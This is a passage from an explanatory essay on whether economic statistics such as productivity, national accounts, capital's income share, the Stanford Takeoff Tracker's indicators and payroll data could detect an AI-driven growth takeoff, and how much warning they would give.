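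These estimates depend on stock prices. When a firm's market value exceeds its recorded assets, the method attributes much of the difference to hidden investment. If investors overvalue the firm because they are too optimistic about AI, the method will count the excess as useful reorganisation.

Flat productivity could also mean that a technology is disappointing. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, lists three explanations for the weak productivity figures of the computer age: poor statistics, exaggerated promises and a long transition. David favours the last, but warns that the gains are not guaranteed, because firms may spend years on methods they eventually abandon. A J-curve and a failed investment can both begin with a dip in productivity, so the dip is not evidence that a takeoff is coming.

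### How AI disappears in the national accounts

National accounts are the official statistics on a country's output and income, including gross domestic product (GDP). In *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada working paper, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) argue that these accounts make AI unusually hard to see.

GDP counts final goods and services, and AI that a business buys is usually an intermediate input. Suppose an insurer spends $5 on AI to handle a policy that it sells for $100. GDP includes the $100 policy but does not count the $5 separately. If the AI becomes ten times better at the same price, GDP changes only if the insurer uses the improvement, for example to sell more policies, charge less for them or free staff to produce something else.

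AI spending is also spread across many categories, including cloud computing, software and professional services. Korinek and McKelvey estimate the total by imagining all American data centres and AI laboratories on an island that imports electricity and labour from everyone else. They put the island's GDP at about $42 billion in 2023 and $251 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure is close to the revenue of America's scheduled passenger airlines, and less than 1% of American GDP.

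The island's estimated output grew by about 2,600% a year after adjusting for the falling price of AI performance, compared with 145% before. Measured in 2023 prices, its output in 2025 was $31 trillion, more than the American economy produced in 2023. Nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices. People use most of the extra AI because it has become cheap, often for things that are worth little to them. The adjusted figure is therefore a better measure of what AI systems can produce than of how much richer they have made anyone.

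If all of these quality improvements had passed directly into final goods and services, American growth would have been two percentage points higher in 2024 and four points higher in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey give these figures as upper bounds and do not claim that today's headline statistics are far wrong. They accept earlier findings that mismeasurement of the internet and computer chips was real but too small to explain slow productivity growth.

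Korinek and McKelvey expect AI to differ from chips if it becomes a close substitute for workers. Better chips mostly helped people do their jobs, so the number of people limited the gains. Once AI can replace people, customers may compare its price with wages instead of with last year's AI. Its price could then fall more slowly, and growth in AI capacity would translate into GDP growth much more directly. They warn that this could happen abruptly, after years in which official figures showed very little.

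Data centre construction appears in GDP quickly because it counts as investment. It can raise growth before AI has made any customer more productive, though imported chips add nothing to GDP on net because statisticians subtract imports. A rise in GDP that comes mostly from construction is evidence that companies expect AI to be valuable.

### When workers keep the time they save

Some gains from AI never become output. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 South Korean workers in May and June 2025. Those who had used generative AI for work in the previous week said it reduced their working time by 3.8% on average, or 1.4% when averaged across all workers, including non-users. About half of the users saved almost no time, and a small group saved more than 20%.

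Suh and Oh also asked users how their output compared with before they had AI. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, so people who saved a lot of time did not tend to increase their output more than people who saved none. Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly took the gains as leisure during the working day. If employers still pay for the same hours and get the same output, measured labour productivity doesn't change, even though work has become easier.

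The output figures are rough guesses, and 36% of users said they produced less than before, often because they were not used to the tools. A near-zero correlation doesn't mean that average output stayed the same. But even if American workers had turned all of the growth in their time savings between early 2025 and early 2026 into extra output, the effect would have been hard to detect, because it would have added only about 0.6 percentage points to productivity growth, well within its normal fluctuations.

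### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed tests for a takeoff that use economic statistics other than output. He defines a singularity as a point after which progress in computing and AI makes economic growth rise sharply. In his model, the outcome depends mainly on how easily information technology can replace other inputs, especially labour. If replacement is easy, an economy can use its output to build more machines, which produce still more output, without running short of workers. The owners of capital then receive a growing share of income, eventually close to 100%.

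Nordhaus derived six tests from this model:

- firms can easily substitute capital for labour;
- productivity growth is rising;
- capital's share of income is rising;
- the amount of capital per unit of output is rising, perhaps at an accelerating rate;
- computers and software make up a growing share of capital;
- a growing amount of productivity growth is missing from the official accounts.

The economist Robin Hanson notes in *Failed Singularity Model* that the evidence went against a singularity on four of Nordhaus's six tests. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, which a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, takes to mean not before 2100. His data predate modern language models, so his conclusion is weak evidence about the present.

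The Takeoff Tracker, introduced in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, applies three of these tests to current American data: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital. The Lab left out substitutability and unrecorded productivity because nobody publishes regular, reliable figures for them. It left out capital per unit of output because a takeoff could push that ratio either way. David and Wright's findings on electrification support this choice. The ratio fell in 15 of 17 groups of manufacturing industries during the productivity surge of the 1920s, so a test for a rising ratio would have missed the surge.

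The Lab added other measures, for a total of 12. Two of them track what share of each dollar spent on a product goes to the owners of capital instead of to workers, counting the whole supply chain. A share of 100% would mean that machines could make the product, and the machines that make it, without human labour.

The table shows the May 2026 ratings from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). The Lab updates them monthly.

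| Indicator | Evidence of takeoff | Recent behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Near its historical average |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Neutral | High, but not clearly outside its historical range |
| Capital's share of income | Strong | Still rising, as before |
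| Capital's share of spending on electronics, including suppliers | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
| Highest such share in any industry | Neutral | Flat, and below its earlier peak |
| Information processing equipment as a share of all business equipment | Mild | Back to the levels of the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and research capital | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
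| Software and research as a share of business capital | Strong | Still rising, as before |
| Growth in energy use | Neutral | Near its historical average |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Slightly above its historical average |

Seven indicators are neutral, three give mild evidence and two give strong evidence. The Lab sees no decisive evidence of takeoff in these results.

### How the Tracker decides what counts as evidence

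The Tracker rates each indicator by comparing recent data with what chance alone might have produced. The Lab first fits a straight-line trend to the indicator up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. The fit allows for the fact that a high value tends to follow another high value. The Lab then simulates many possible paths for the years after 2019, which gives a range of expected values, and compares the indicator's average over the past year with that range:

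- at or below the 20th percentile, the indicator contradicts a takeoff;
- between the 20th and 80th percentiles, it is neutral;
- from the 80th percentile up to the 95th, it is mild evidence;
- at or above the 95th percentile, it is strong evidence.

The Lab centres the simulated paths on the trend's value in 2010, as if the indicator had stopped rising or falling that year. An indicator can therefore give strong evidence of takeoff just by continuing its earlier trend.

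Suppose capital's share of income was 35% in 2010 and rises by 0.3 percentage points a year, varying around that trend with a standard deviation of one point. The Tracker's baseline would be about 35% in every later year, and any share above about 36.6% would count as strong evidence of an AI takeoff. The share would reach 38% in 2020, so it would have counted as strong evidence two years before ChatGPT came out. If the Lab had extended the trend instead, the baseline for 2026 would be 39.8%, the same as the share itself, and the rating would be neutral.

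The same rule can delay a real signal when an indicator had been falling. If a share fell by 0.3 points a year until 2019 and then rose at the same rate, it would not return to its 2010 level until 2028. It would need about three more years to count as even mild evidence.

The Lab chose this rule deliberately. It counts an indicator that had been declining as evidence for a takeoff only once the indicator has recovered to a higher level, and it treats a persistent upward trend as evidence in itself. This is reasonable for judging whether the economy is moving towards one in which capital does most of the work. But a takeoff is a change in speed, and the rule can't distinguish a faster rise from a steady one. The Lab says both indicators it rates as strong evidence are continuing their historical upward trends, which began long before modern AI.

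Three of the other ten indicators show mild evidence, but about two of the ten would be at or above the 80th percentile by chance if nothing had changed since 2010. Information processing equipment has at least changed direction, but its share began to recover around 2015, too early for language models to be the cause. The Lab could make the Tracker more useful for measuring speed by also publishing ratings based on extended trends.

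The real interest rate might give earlier warning than the other neutral indicators. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders would demand higher interest before output began to rise. However, this would happen only if enough investors expected a takeoff, and interest rates also rise for other reasons, such as heavy government borrowing.

### What payroll data can rule out

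*AI and the Two Margins of Work* uses payroll data to test how suddenly AI could have affected the American economy. In its model, AI reduces the labour needed for existing products, while firms take time to sell more of those products and to develop new ones. Paid hours therefore fall before they recover. The table shows how far they fall if AI's computing efficiency rises by 50%, depending on how fast it rises.

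| How the gain arrives | Largest fall in paid hours |
|---|---|
| All at once | About 4.6% |
| Over two years, if firms are slow to expand | 1.1% to 1.9% |
| Over seven years, in the main case | 0.23% |

Payroll data up to the first quarter of 2026 show no fall like the one in the sudden case. A fall of 0.23% would be much harder to find. It would amount to roughly 370,000 American jobs over almost four years, or about 8,000 a month, and the sampling error of the monthly payroll survey is more than ten times that. The data therefore can't distinguish a gain that spreads over seven years from no effect.

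The lack of a clear link between industries' exposure to language models and their job losses doesn't settle the question either, because the estimated difference of 1.1 percentage points has a standard error of 1.9. The test also applies only to a gain as large as the one in the model, so a much smaller sudden gain could have gone unnoticed. Even the larger fall would have been harder to identify than the model suggests, because the same years included the recovery from the pandemic.

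Payroll records could also make the fall look larger and longer than it is. They miss founders who don't yet pay themselves a salary and freelancers who work for new businesses. If new work took an average of one to three years to enter the records, the true fall of 0.23% would look like a fall of 0.6 to 1.0%, and the recovery could appear almost five years late.

A real effect should appear sooner in the hiring of young people for jobs exposed to AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks this with records from 25,000 firms that use the payroll company ADP. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations has shrunk by 3.8% a year since ChatGPT's launch, while it has grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Across all ages, employment has grown by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed. The youngest group made up only 7.4% of the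 sample, so even a large change among them barely affects the total.

Economists disagree about whether AI caused the fall in junior hiring. One study the Lab cites finds a similar fall but attributes it to remote work. A Danish study finds the same pattern by age, but no link to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Hiring data can give an earlier warning than total employment, but the warning is more likely to be false.

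### How much warning would output give?

The time needed to notice a change in growth depends largely on its size. Suppose annual output growth normally has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. A lasting rise of one point would then take about six years to meet the Tracker's standard for strong evidence, and a rise of two points would take about a year and a half. A rise of ten points would be obvious within months.

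The two invented economies used earlier to compare definitions of takeoff show how this affects lead time. AI capabilities followed the same four-year path in both, but firms adopted AI as it improved in economy A and barely used it until the fourth year in economy B. Suppose both governments track average growth over the past year, treat a value above the 95th percentile as an alarm, and receive each quarter's figures a month after the quarter ends.

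| | Alarm | Time left until AI can do all cognitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Economy A | Month 16 | 32 months |
| Economy B | Month 40 | 8 months |

The alarm comes one-third of the way through the takeoff in A and five-sixths of the way through in B. Real governments would probably have less time left, because they would first have to rule out other explanations, such as a rebound from a recession. A productivity J-curve would delay the alarm further by holding down measured output while firms reorganised.

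If firms needed two years to reorganise around AI, output figures would give no warning of the 18-month takeoff that the AI Futures Project expects at full speed. They would also give no warning if AI became dangerous before it was widely useful, which is Kokotajlo's objection to using output as a measure. Output figures would still give useful warning of later effects on jobs and tax revenue, because those effects depend on firms adopting AI.
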